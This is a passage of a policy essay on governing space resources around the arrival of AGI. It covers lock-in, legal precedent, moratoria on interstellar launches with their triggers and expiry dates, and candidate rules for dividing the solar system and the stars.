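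MacAskill also thinks that rulers could turn temporary power into permanent power, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A regime that is very likely to last ten years uses them to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure the next forty. This can make its power permanent only if the risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the regime has a 90% chance of surviving each period, its chance of still being in power after ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is only 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime's chance of lasting indefinitely is about 81%. AGI-enforced institutions could plausibly make each period safer than the last, but nobody has built one.

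MacAskill expects, based on judgement rather than a model, that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover. He makes a good case that some decisions could last, but is less convincing on whether anyone can predict their value. A permanent treaty based on a bad idea would be worse than no treaty, so this uncertainty is a reason to favour early rules that keep choices open.

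Space rules written today face another gap, because most of the mechanisms MacAskill describes exist only after AGI. An AI can preserve a rule only if somebody with power still wants that rule when they build the AI. MacAskill suggests that America's founders might have shaped the far future in this way, but only if the United States won the race to superintelligence and put their values into its institutions. Lunar principles agreed in 2027 would likewise need powerful supporters when AGI is built.

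### From lunar ice to other stars

The usual view is that an early agreement might last through a chain of precedents, in which rules for lunar mining shape those for asteroids, which in turn shape those for stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on space by about 2027, and point out that the last important one, the Outer Space Treaty, has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. But the principles now being drafted may not be binding, and for decades hardly anyone had the means to break the treaty. The Moon Agreement, only twelve years younger, has had little influence on the states that fly to the Moon.

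International law has no binding precedent of the kind that British or American courts follow, and a judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the parties to that case. But a practice may become customary law if enough states follow it because they believe the law allows it, and others accept this. In 1957, for example, the Soviet Union sent Sputnik over dozens of countries without asking them, and their governments did not object. Free passage in orbit soon became accepted law, and it now protects thousands of satellites.

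The law of the sea shows that a precedent can fail. For generations, the main maritime powers held that a country's waters ended three nautical miles from its coast. When companies learned to drill offshore and fleets began to fish far from home, governments claimed more of the sea. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, coastal states have rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore.

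The Sputnik precedent, which gave powerful states more freedom, lasted, while the three-mile limit, which restrained them just as offshore resources became valuable, did not. Two cases can't establish a general pattern, but the strongest states have little reason to overturn a rule that favours them. A permissive rule on lunar mining would therefore probably carry over to larger operations more easily than a restrictive one. The precedent argument is thus a better reason to avoid careless permission than to expect a good lunar rule to spread.

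The Outer Space Treaty refers throughout to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", so any general reading of Article II that lets a company own lunar ice also lets it own metal from Ceres, with hardly any need for precedent. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that the other bodies are an afterthought in this wording, though they hold vastly more material than the Moon.

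The link between rules for asteroids and rules for stars is weaker. Settling another star system means taking a whole territory, and a rule about ore doesn't decide who may do that. But an unlimited right to own extracted material could let someone claim a whole planet by having machines turn it into more machines. Drafters could prevent this with one sentence limiting the scale of the right.

Governments can also change how they read a treaty without changing its text. Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, a paper from a left-wing think tank, argues that until recently they read the Outer Space Treaty as banning every form of appropriation, including of resources, and that companies and their allies are now reinterpreting it. The paper overstates the earlier agreement, since states kept and traded Moon samples for decades, but it is right that opinion has moved. A commentary published by the Stimson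 Center, an American security think tank, rejects the Artemis Accords' reading of Article II and notes that China set up a BRICS committee on space exploration in 2022, which might grow into a rival to the Accords. If two blocs follow different practices, perhaps neither practice will become general law.

Habits could matter as much as law. 80,000 Hours warns that a race to put the first people on Mars, or the first permanent buildings on the Moon, could establish uncooperative norms that last. If separate groups then settled beyond Earth without much governance, it would be harder to get everyone to agree on anything later, including a ban on a dangerous weapon. Governments need only expect their rivals to behave as they did last time for this to happen, even if no court follows precedent.

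### Why early rules might not matter

Carson Ezell, replying on the EA Forum to a sceptic of a research project on the future of space, agreed that there was a "high probability" that concrete space regulations made before AGI would not be very important, especially in the worst scenarios. Only part of the project would deal with them. He still expected the values of the leading space powers to matter a great deal and some of the framework to remain after AGI. He also suggested using space to test forms of governance that might later suit AI.

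Ezell's concession is reasonable. A country with overwhelming power could ignore the Outer Space Treaty or leave it with a year's notice. Even well-meaning governments might rewrite it, because they would know far more about what space industry could do. If space becomes important only late in an intelligence explosion, as Forethought suspects, governments would have better advice by the time they needed it.

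The sceptic can also argue that if AGI froze the rules and inequalities that existed when it arrived, it would freeze dictatorships, class divisions and the military balance too. Nobody could repair all of these in ten years, so preventing the freeze would make more sense than perfecting asteroid law first. This is a strong objection to writing a complete space code before AGI. It is much weaker against a rule that prevents an irreversible act, such as launching settling probes, because that rule is itself a way to prevent the freeze.

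How far the sceptic is right depends mostly on whether several countries can still resist one another after AGI. If they can, they can plan a joint response around a clear rule. Existing texts would also give them a starting point for new negotiations when nobody has months to spare.

### Four questions sorted

The tests give different results for four questions that governments could take up.

| Question | Will it arise before AI can help? | What could close the window? | Do the parties still not know who will win? |
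|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of extracted lunar material | Yes | The United Nations principles due in 2027, and growing practice under national laws | Partly, since few states can mine soon |
| Limits on self-replicating machines | Possibly | The first working factory | Yes, since nobody has one |
| Shares in the solar system | In part | A clear lead in AI, robots or rockets | Less as leads become clearer |
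| Claims on other stars | Probably not | The first launch of settling probes | Mostly |

Governments should settle who owns extracted lunar material now, but only for small quantities. The issue has already arisen, and countries will keep deciding it through national law whether or not the United Nations acts. Lunar ice matters little to the far future, but a permissive rule with no limit could be used to justify consuming whole asteroids. A limit such as a million tonnes would prevent this. It would not affect the missions planned today, but an operator that began with one tonne and doubled its extraction every month would reach the limit in 20 months.

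A committee that works by consensus may be unable to agree on a number. It could instead adopt a weaker statement that small-scale practice is no evidence of what the Outer Space Treaty allows at larger scales. Similarly, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provides that nothing states do while it is in force can support a claim to territory. Governments can wait until there are profits to decide who receives them.

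Governments need to agree early on who is responsible for self-replicating machines, but they can settle the technical limits later. Nobody knows what a self-replicating factory will look like, so a cap on its mass or rate of copying written now would probably regulate the wrong thing. Governments already understand the question of responsibility, though, and could agree that a named state answers for every copy, however many generations removed from the machine that left Earth, and that nobody starts such a factory off Earth without giving notice. They might manage to negotiate this after the first factory starts work if the number of factories doubles every year, but not if it doubles every month.

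Other preparation would make the later decisions easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that collecting good data and writing well-defined questions now could let AI help with a problem months sooner. For factories, this could mean recording how automated plants on Earth grow and which parts they import, and having rival states try out inspection methods on each other.

Shares in the solar system are harder to settle, because the best time to bargain comes before anyone knows enough to choose a good formula. A lead in AI could become obvious well before anyone starts a Dyson swarm. Governments should try to agree early on a guaranteed minimum for each party and leave the formula for dividing the rest until later. That minimum should be enough to keep a country secure and prosperous, which could take only a tiny fraction of the total.

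The ignorance argument works for the United States and China but does little for other countries. In the square-root example, a country with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning everything would accept a millionth of the whole, and its rivals would have no selfish reason to offer it much more. Such a country's bargaining power comes from its ability to block a text in the United Nations committee. Smaller countries therefore have a reason to press for a guaranteed minimum now, while the spacefaring powers still want a text.

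Governments should ban launches to other stars early, but put off allocating claims there for as long as they can. MacAskill suggests that any new law or treaty could include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. He thinks this could be accepted without much resistance. That may be optimistic for a committee whose members dispute even minor wording, but no government would have to give up any current plans.

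The reason for leaving the allocation open is that people alive today are probably wrong about important things. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that almost every society so far has made serious moral errors, and that settling space could copy ours irreversibly across the universe. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every interstellar probe carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a few universal rules. Supporters of this proposal accept that choosing the rules would itself be a lock-in event, so they want people to reflect on them before any probe leaves, even if this means delay.

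Waiting for better advice is also risky, because AIs could become able to build and launch the probes long before they can help anyone decide who should own the stars. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario in which people work alongside roughly human-level AIs for years, one of its authors favoured mostly handing such questions over to AIs by that stage, but agreed that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and might not happen by default. If it doesn't, a ban that ended as soon as superintelligence arrived could end too early.

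## Designing a delay: moratoria, triggers and expiry dates

A moratorium is an agreed ban on an activity until some date or event. Any moratorium, such as one on launching probes to other stars, could end too early, too late or never. Governments can choose a sensible end point only if they know what they want the time for and what would be lost by waiting.

### The long reflection

The worry about copying moral mistakes across the universe also motivates the best-known proposal for waiting. The philosopher Toby Ord wants humanity to reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level, then work out what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible, a period he calls the Long Reflection (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). He guesses that it would be worth spending centuries on this, and longer on a decision about other galaxies, since the journeys take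 millions of years.

MacAskill was using the term in 2018 and has suggested much longer periods, of ten thousand or even a million years. He compares humanity to someone who ought to spend at least a few minutes thinking before choosing a career. For a civilisation that might last billions of years, he says, tens of thousands of years are equivalent to those few minutes. He also thinks it would be reckless to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He would have them produce arguments while people kept the final judgement, perhaps handing it over gradually.

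Ord would let ordinary life continue during the Long Reflection. He compares it to the Renaissance, which went on for centuries across many fields, and asks only that people be confident of the broad direction before each potentially irreversible step. If one option would close off many others, he suggests delaying it or requiring a large supermajority. He accepts some tension between keeping options open and protecting humanity from catastrophe, which means locking in some constraints.

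The economist Robin Hanson criticized the proposal in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that societies change through many small choices that push the same way, and that within a few decades these add up to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require far more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that control would amount to a world government. He also expects that people would get used to a static society and come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

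Some defenders reply that the Long Reflection would forbid only changes that are irreversible in principle. But almost anything short of extinction can be reversed with enough resources, so the rule would either forbid very little or depend on somebody deciding which changes are too hard to reverse. Others cite the fact that for most of history people lived in societies that hardly changed, but nobody had to prevent those societies from changing.

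A better reply is that governments can delay space settlement without pausing everything else. Hanson allows that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and launching interstellar probes is a single activity that only a few states or companies could attempt. His strong objection to a pause on social change is therefore much weaker against a pause on launches. A narrow pause also avoids the worry in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* that restrictions on physical progress could damage people's reasoning and their capacity for moral progress.

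It's less clear that people would use the time well. Lukas Gloor, who writes about preventing future suffering, points out that leaving a decision to wise descendants helps only if wise descendants are in charge, and in that case most of the bad outcomes have already been avoided. If a dictator controlled the solar system in 2100, a ban that expired that year would only have postponed his choice. Ord, asked whether the Long Reflection would turn into ordinary politics, agreed that political debate today falls far short of what he has in mind. He wants conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years. A moratorium can provide time to reach them, but it can't ensure that the discussion is good enough.

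### What a century would cost

The classic estimate of what delay costs comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with the 10¹³ or so stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes ours. He assumes that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. The number of minds that could exist at once is then

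10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸,

so every century of delay forgoes about 10³⁸ human lifetimes. If simulated minds don't count, and each star supports only ten billion biological people, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should care much more about the chance of ever settling the stars than about how soon it happens. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. He calculates that cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years.

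Much of Bostrom's loss is energy that stars radiate while nobody uses it. Delay also puts some galaxies out of reach for good, because the expansion of space is carrying them away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that anything sent from Earth now, even light, could reach only galaxies that are currently within 16.5 billion light years. There are about 20 billion of them, twice the number that MacAskill and Moorhouse use. The radius shrinks by about one light year a year, and since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost in a century is

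3 × 100 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁸,

or about one part in 55 million. Ord rounds the yearly loss to one part in 5 billion, which gives one part in 50 million for a century.

Ord estimates the absolute loss at about three galaxies for each year of delay, so a century's delay would lose about 300. At 100 billion stars each, these galaxies would hold three times as many stars as Bostrom counts in the whole Virgo Supercluster. But Ord argues in *The precipice* (2020) that the relative loss is what matters, and that small improvements would make up for it. If the delay let engineers build probes that travelled 1.8 metres per second faster, about the speed of a brisk walk, the probes could reach as many galaxies as they would have without the delay. A one-in-50-million improvement in the chance of success would also be enough. A million-year delay would lose only about 0.02% of the reachable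 galaxies, though a billion-year delay would lose about 20%.

These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that the limits may not hold if that model is wrong. The figures also depend on nobody else settling the same galaxies. Bostrom notes that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that another civilisation won't get there first. Such competition would increase the losses from delay by an amount nobody can estimate.

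Someone who cares mainly about people alive now would calculate the loss from delay differently. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, failing to create future people harms nobody, so Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives don't count. The loss depends on whether people alive today live long enough to benefit. With a century's delay, a 40-year-old with a normal lifespan would lose everything she could have gained from space, rather than one part in 50 million.

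Bostrom thinks there is at least a 1% chance that medicine or AI will let some people now alive survive until space settlement. Their gain could be astronomical if extra resources kept improving their lives, for instance by expanding their minds and giving them billions of years of experience. He admits it is uncertain whether resources would keep helping this much, because Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. On these assumptions, a person-affecting view has to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before settlement. It therefore gives speed much more weight than a view that counts every future life.

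This is a strong argument against slowing medicine but a weak one against pausing interstellar launches. A 40-year-old needs treatments for ageing, which don't depend on sending a probe to another galaxy. If she gets them and lives for a billion years, she loses the same small share as everyone else by waiting a century for the galaxies. A long ban on industry *within* the solar system is harder to defend, because it could hold back the wealth and research that might keep her alive.

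### What to restrict, and who would do it

MacAskill's essay for Forethought distinguishes three things a rule could cover: the number of objects in orbit, the use of resources elsewhere in the solar system, and everything beyond it. Forethought's list of projects adds careful regulation and export controls on the technology for self-replication. These restrictions would have very different drawbacks.

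| Restricted activity | Cost of a long ban | How others might notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Launches above a quota | High from the first day, since satellites depend on launches | Governments already track rockets |
| Extraction above a tonnage limit | Low until industry on Earth nears its limits, then very high | Waste heat, ships and inspections |
| Factories that copy themselves off Earth | Similar to extraction, but the ban bites sooner | Hard to tell from ordinary factories without inspecting them |
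| Interstellar probes | Almost nothing for people alive now, and one part in 50 million per century overall | Fast probes need enormous power, while slow ones look like science missions |

Energy production on Earth has room for about 13 doublings, so if it doubled every year, a hundred-year ban on large-scale extraction in space would do little to limit growth for the first 13 years or so. For the remaining 87, it would hold the world economy to roughly a billionth of the energy available from the Sun, and the pressure to break the ban would be intense. MacAskill counts this gap, about nine orders of magnitude, as a benefit, because it limits how far an industrial explosion can go. Governments could perhaps use a ban to gain a decade for negotiating shares, but relying on one for a century would be unwise.

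A ban on interstellar probes could last much longer. MacAskill suggests a possible exception for travel that inspectors have verified as scientific. Some exception is necessary because five spacecraft, including the two Voyagers, are already leaving the solar system. But the self-copying payload in Armstrong and Sandberg's design weighs only 30 grams, so a science mission could easily carry one. Inspectors would therefore need to check whether anything on board can build things, rather than the mission's stated purpose. They could do this under Forethought's proposal for intense review of payloads on all launches beyond orbit.

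Governments could impose these restrictions by treaty, or the leading countries could act alone. MacAskill thinks American decisions would matter most because they could set precedents. Since governments already have to authorise their own companies' missions, the United States could ban self-copying payloads through its launch licences without other countries' agreement. That would cover most of the world's launch capacity but not China's.

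Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* mentions another route, in which governments agree that the Outer Space Treaty already makes grabbing resources on a first-come basis illegal. This would work like a moratorium without an end date, because nobody could lawfully take resources on a large scale until governments had agreed on a new rule.

### Triggers and end dates

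States may be more willing to accept limits that don't apply yet. MacAskill suggests "if... then" agreements, which take effect only if an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The 1% threshold would probably measure the wrong thing, because the space economy could reach it without anyone mining anything. Stone and colleagues put the space industry at 0.6% already. If it grew by 9% a year while the world economy grew by 3%, it would pass 1% in about nine years.

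The 1% trigger could also come too late. A company that uses all its output to build more factories sells almost nothing, so an asteroid colony could become very large while adding little to the usual measures of economic activity. Even if statisticians counted it properly, industry in space would need fewer than seven doublings to grow from 1% of Earth's economy to the same size. That would take under seven years at one doubling a year, or about seven months at one a month, leaving little time to negotiate.

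A physical trigger would work better than an intelligence explosion. One option is the amount of power that industry uses beyond Earth orbit. This measure excludes orbital data centres, and other countries could estimate it from waste heat. Another option is the first factory off Earth that makes most of its own parts, although governments would need access to the factory to check. An intelligence explosion is much harder to use because AI companies hold most of the evidence, and a company that expected the trigger to restrict it would have a reason to report slower progress.

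Forethought's project list suggests banning interstellar travel until people know how to create and enforce good government across space, or until a date such as 2100. The condition fits the purpose of the ban, but somebody has to decide when it has been met, and governments that want to launch will be the first to claim that it has. A date is easy to verify, but nobody can know now whether people will be able to govern across space by then.

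MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to need reauthorisation after a period such as 20 years. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Alternatively, he suggests that a law could expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. This would tie the law's length to how much thinking had taken place, but the law could expire quickly. If computing power kept growing at the 2.5-fold a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, a law set to last for the amount of computation done in 20 years at today's rate would expire in a little over three years. Opponents of the law could also make it expire sooner by buying more computers.

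Expiry clauses work better for rules whose lapse can be reversed. Governments can negotiate a new rule for dividing up the asteroids if the old one expires, but if a ban on interstellar launches expires, someone can launch a probe that governments cannot call back. Suppose governments adopt a 20-year ban in 2027 and each 20-year renewal has a 90% chance of passing. The ban needs three renewals to last beyond 2100, and the chance of getting all three is about 73%.

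### Intelsat and Antarctica

MacAskill's example of a successful temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In August 1964 the United States and its partners set it up under interim agreements. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and held about 61% of the votes. Other governments disliked this, but only the United States could launch such satellites. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade those governments to join.

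The interim agreements called for permanent arrangements by the start of 1970. Negotiations opened in 1969 and took longer than planned, so the permanent agreements came into force only in February 1973. The network kept running because the interim agreements stayed in force until then. The permanent agreements limited any member to 40% of the votes. Intelsat remained intergovernmental until its members privatised it in 2001.

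The other members of Intelsat could expect their bargaining position to improve, since they were building up their own technical skills and the system needed their traffic. In an industrial explosion, a country that starts behind could be much weaker after five years than at the beginning. A temporary deal would then favour the leader, who could wait for it to expire and demand better terms. Intelsat is therefore a good precedent for temporary rules only when power is stable or spreading.

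The Antarctic Treaty froze a territorial dispute without settling it. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the treaty in December 1959, and it came into force in June 1961. No state had to give up its claim or recognise anyone else's, but none may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force. Each of the original parties may send observers to inspect any station at any time.

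The freeze has held for more than 60 years. No country has made a new claim, and none of the seven has abandoned an old one. Since 1991 any of the treaty's voting members could have called a conference to review it, but none has. In 1988 the parties agreed on a convention to regulate mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. In 1991 the parties instead adopted a protocol banning mining, and it came into force in 1998.

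From 2048, any voting member of the Antarctic Treaty may ask for a conference to review the ban on Antarctic mining. The ban doesn't expire that year, though people often say it does. It stays in place unless a binding set of rules on mining is ready to replace it. This is a useful model for a ban on interstellar launches, because governments can change the rule, but it doesn't lapse if they fail to agree.

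Antarctica was an easier case than space, though. Nobody has found a way to mine there profitably, so the treaty's members have given up very little by keeping it. The asteroids will be just as easy to leave alone until someone can build a factory there, but after that Antarctica will no longer be a good comparison. Both precedents support making an agreement early, while states have little to lose, but neither shows that states would honour it once breaking it became enormously profitable.

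### How a delay could fail

MacAskill describes the basic problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would prefer that both go slowly but fears that the other will secretly speed up. He is fairly optimistic, because spying makes it hard to hide a large project and the two sides face the same choice repeatedly. If one country builds more power stations than it promised, the other can respond the next year.

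This works only if the other side can still respond the next year. Suppose inspectors visit annually and a state starts a secret factory the day after they leave. If the factory doubles its machinery once a year, the state has twice as much by the next visit, and its rivals can catch up. If it doubles every month, the state has about 4,000 times as much, and the other side may have nothing left to threaten it with. Inspectors would have to visit several times in each doubling period, so governments need to measure how fast the first factories copy themselves before they decide how often to inspect.

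A state that secretly launched a small interstellar probe during a moratorium would gain little from it. Getting one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes only as much energy as the world produces in about 24 seconds, assuming perfect engines, so a state could plausibly hide the launch. But if a probe that slow left in 2050 and everyone else launched at 99% of the speed of light in 2100, it would arrive first only at stars within about 5.6 light years, and the Alpha Centauri system is the only one that close. To reach more stars first, a cheating state would need many fast probes, which require a huge power supply that other states would probably see.

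A moratorium could also become permanent, as Hanson feared. If lifting it required every party to agree, a few countries content with the status quo could keep it in place forever. If a hundred parties each had an independent 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 37%. Ord's supermajority is a reasonable compromise. If ending the ban required the agreement of two-thirds or three-quarters of the parties, no country could lift it alone or block everyone else from lifting it.

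The most serious risk is that a pause could give the lead to whoever ignores it. If the United States stopped developing space industry for a year while it led by only a few months, a rival outside the agreement would overtake it. The agreement could let members resume work if anyone else starts a prohibited factory. That would reassure them, but a member that wanted to leave could use a false accusation as an excuse, so they would need to agree in advance on what counts as proof. MacAskill points out that a country or coalition with a large lead can slow down without an agreement and still stay ahead. However, everyone else then depends on its good intentions.

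A fixed end date creates another danger, because a ban on claims doesn't stop anyone from preparing to make them. When the American government opened part of Oklahoma to settlers at noon on 22 April 1889, about 50,000 people were waiting at the border to race for land. Some had already slipped in and hidden near the best plots. A ban on interstellar probes that simply ended in 2100 could produce a similar race, with every capable state spending the 2090s building launchers. To avoid this, governments would have to agree before the ban ended on how to divide the stars and how to hold distant settlers to the agreement.

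## Dividing space resources: the candidate rules tested

Governments that agree to delay will eventually have to agree on shares. Governments could let whoever arrives first keep what they reach, divide resources equally among people or states, sell the resources and share the money, put them under a common authority, or leave most of them untouched. They could also combine these rules, as they already do for satellite orbits and tried to do for minerals on the deep seabed.

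### Locke's condition

The best-known defence of a first-come rule comes from the English philosopher John Locke. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that the earth belongs to everyone in common, but that people who gather acorns or plough a field make them their own through their work, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. National laws on space mining give companies ownership of the ore they mine on much the same reasoning, and the governments that passed these laws are the rule's main supporters.

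Taking a tonne of lunar ice, or one asteroid out of a million, easily meets Locke's condition, but building a dense swarm of solar collectors close to the Sun doesn't, because the swarm shades everything built further out. Fast growth makes the cases in between hard to judge. An industry that doubles every year will have used only half of the asteroid belt one year before it uses all of it, so it seems to meet the condition until shortly before the belt runs out.

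Robert Nozick identified a deeper problem with the rule in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If the last taker breaks the rule by leaving nothing for others, then the person before also broke it by leaving nothing the last taker could take without breaking it, and so on back to the first taker. Nozick therefore required only that nobody end up worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned. A company could take every asteroid and still pass that test, since nobody uses them now.

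Left-libertarians, who accept private property but think natural resources belong to everyone equally, instead compare each person's position with an equal share. They think a company that takes more than its share owes everyone else compensation. Their comparison suits space better because the main danger in the solar system is that one country outgrows all the others without making anyone poorer, and Nozick's test doesn't count that as a harm.

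### What a race wastes

A first-come rule also encourages rivals to spend much of a resource's value on reaching it first. Suppose two countries compete for asteroids worth V. One spends a, the other spends b, and each gets a share in proportion to its spending. The first country's net gain is

V × a ÷ (a + b) − a.

A country will keep spending until one more unit of spending brings in only one unit's worth of asteroids, which happens when V × b ÷ (a + b)² = 1. If the countries are equal, then a = b and each spends a quarter of V, so together they use up half the prize's value. With n equal rivals, each spends V × (n − 1) ÷ n², and the total loss is (n − 1) ÷ n of the prize's value.

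| Rivals | Each spends | Total lost | Each gains from racing | Each gains from an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 4% | 20% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 99% | 0.01% | 1% |

Ten rivals would each gain ten times as much by splitting the prize equally as by racing for it. This gives even purely selfish governments a reason to share, but the reason weakens when one of them is ahead. If one of two countries gets about 2.4 times as much effect from each unit of spending as the other, it can expect racing to bring it half the prize's value after subtracting what it spends. With any larger advantage, it would refuse an equal split.

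The loss also depends on how strongly effort affects the result. Economists represent this by raising each side's spending to a power, R, before comparing the two. Two equal rivals each spend R/4 of the prize's value, so together they lose 5% of the prize when R is 0.1 and all of it when R is 2. When R is above 2, neither side has a single best amount to spend, and both have to randomise. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* examines how rivals in that position sometimes spend more than the prize is worth.

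The contest model overstates the waste in one way, because a country that races to the asteroids builds rockets and factories it can use afterwards. It understates the waste if the rivals fight.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applied similar reasoning to the stars to try to explain why astronomers see no aliens. In its model, settlers send small ships, or seeds, to "oases" such as stars, grow there and send out more seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to land keeps it. After enough generations, the settlers at the frontier all descend from those who moved fastest, whatever the others wanted. An oasis at the front produces a great many seeds, but on average only one survives to settle another oasis. Settlers left behind want to leave again as soon as they can. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes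 the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, which here include most of the stars' light.

His result requires many generations of settlers who are free to behave differently from one another. He lists property rights and coordination between colonies among the things his model leaves out. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The model is therefore best read as describing settlement without any rule.

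Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that a race has to waste so much. If probes fly directly to other galaxies, there are few generations in which the fastest can crowd out the rest. Extra speed also soon takes a great deal of material. With perfect engines, a group that turns a fraction f of its material into probes and the rest into launch energy reaches a speed of √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Turning half its material into energy gets its probes to 87% of light speed. Turning nine-tenths into energy gets them to 99.5%, but leaves enough material for only a fifth as many probes. Dust and radiation set a further limit on speed. In the contest, R would be small once everyone is near that limit.

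Sandberg also shows why rivals would push towards the limit anyway. Over a billion light years, a speed advantage of one part in a billion brings a probe to its target a year earlier. If two groups start from the same place with the same technology, the richer can match every probe its rival sends with a slightly faster one and take everything. The poorer group's best hope is to launch secretly or gamble on risky probes. Sandberg warns that bad ground rules could still cause major waste once settlers are too far apart to coordinate, because the same resources might achieve 10³⁰ times as much if saved for the far future.

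A race that starts from one solar system can waste at most that solar system's resources, a negligible share of the 10²¹ stars at stake. The waste becomes enormous only if settlers keep racing from every star they reach, as Hanson assumes. The waste argument is therefore strongest for the asteroids and the Sun, where racers would use up resources that people alive now could use. For other galaxies, the bigger objection to a first-come rule is that whoever is richest on launch day gets nearly all of them.

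### Equal shares for everyone alive

Forethought's tentatively promising ideas include dividing the solar system's resources evenly among everyone alive, with portions reserved for future generations. The argument is that nobody made the asteroids or the Sun, so nobody has a better claim to them than anyone else. Even split among 8 billion people, each resource would give everyone a very large share.

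| Resource | Total | Share per person |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, over a quarter of what reaches Earth |
| Main asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | 300 million tonnes |
| Stars in the Milky Way | 100 to 400 billion | 12 to 50 |
| Galaxies within reach | 10 to 20 billion | 1 to 2.5 |

Giving everyone the same number of stars would not divide resources equally, because about three-quarters of stars are red dwarfs, which give off a few per cent of the Sun's light or less. Instead, each person would need to own an equal fraction of the whole, like shares in a company.

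Reserving half for future generations would cut today's allocation in the Milky Way to between 6 and 25 stars per person. Deciding how to release the reserve is harder, because nobody knows how many generations there will be. If each generation takes half of what remains, the reserve never runs out, but the eleventh generation gets about a thousandth of what the first did. With leases that returned each person's claim to the pool at death, nobody would have to guess how many people will ever live. If some people never died, the leases would need a fixed term instead.

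A serious practical objection to equal shares is that they may not stay equal. In 1992 the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people had no idea what the vouchers were worth and sold them for a few dollars, and a small group of buyers ended up controlling much of Russian industry. Hardly anyone could judge the value of 300 million tonnes of asteroid either, and a hungry family would have good reason to sell early. The first recipients therefore need part of their share to be something they cannot sell.

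### Claimants who can be copied

Equal shares also work only if nobody can easily add claimants. Digital minds would break this condition. These are software copies of human brains, or AI systems, that may have experiences of their own. If one of them could copy itself every day, and each copy did the same, there would be more than 8 billion after 33 days. They would then hold over half of all shares.

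A per-head rule would start another race, with rivals creating more claimants instead of building rockets. The calculation is the same as before, since each side's share is its own number of minds divided by the total. The race could also leave biological people without enough to live on. On Bostrom's assumptions, the Sun could power about 10²⁵ simulated human minds. An equal share of its output would then be about 38 watts each, less than the roughly 100 watts a human body uses.

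Counting only people alive on a fixed date would end this race to create claimants. But if digital minds can suffer or flourish, the rule would exclude most of those whose lives the resources affect, because they came later. Another rule would let a copy inherit part of the original's share, so a thousand versions of one person would each hold a thousandth of it. Anyone who created a new mind from scratch would have to give it a share of their own holdings, so nobody would gain by mass-producing minds.

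The endowment rule still doesn't settle how much a new mind should get, or who would speak for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that companies could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, so society couldn't rely on them to protest as oppressed people have done. Protection from mistreatment should therefore not depend on owning anything. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill says commitments on AI rights and the use of space resources should be temporary. An inheritance rule with a review date fits that advice, unlike a permanent list of owners drawn up before anyone understands digital minds.

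### Shares by state, and the case of satellite orbits

Diplomats would find it easier to give shares to states, because states sign treaties and already have institutions to receive money. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations got an equal share, the share per citizen would be more than 100,000 times as large in Tuvalu as in India. If shares followed population, the United States would get about 4%, although it may soon have nearly all the world's launch capacity. Under either formula, the money might never reach the people, since a dictator would collect his country's share.

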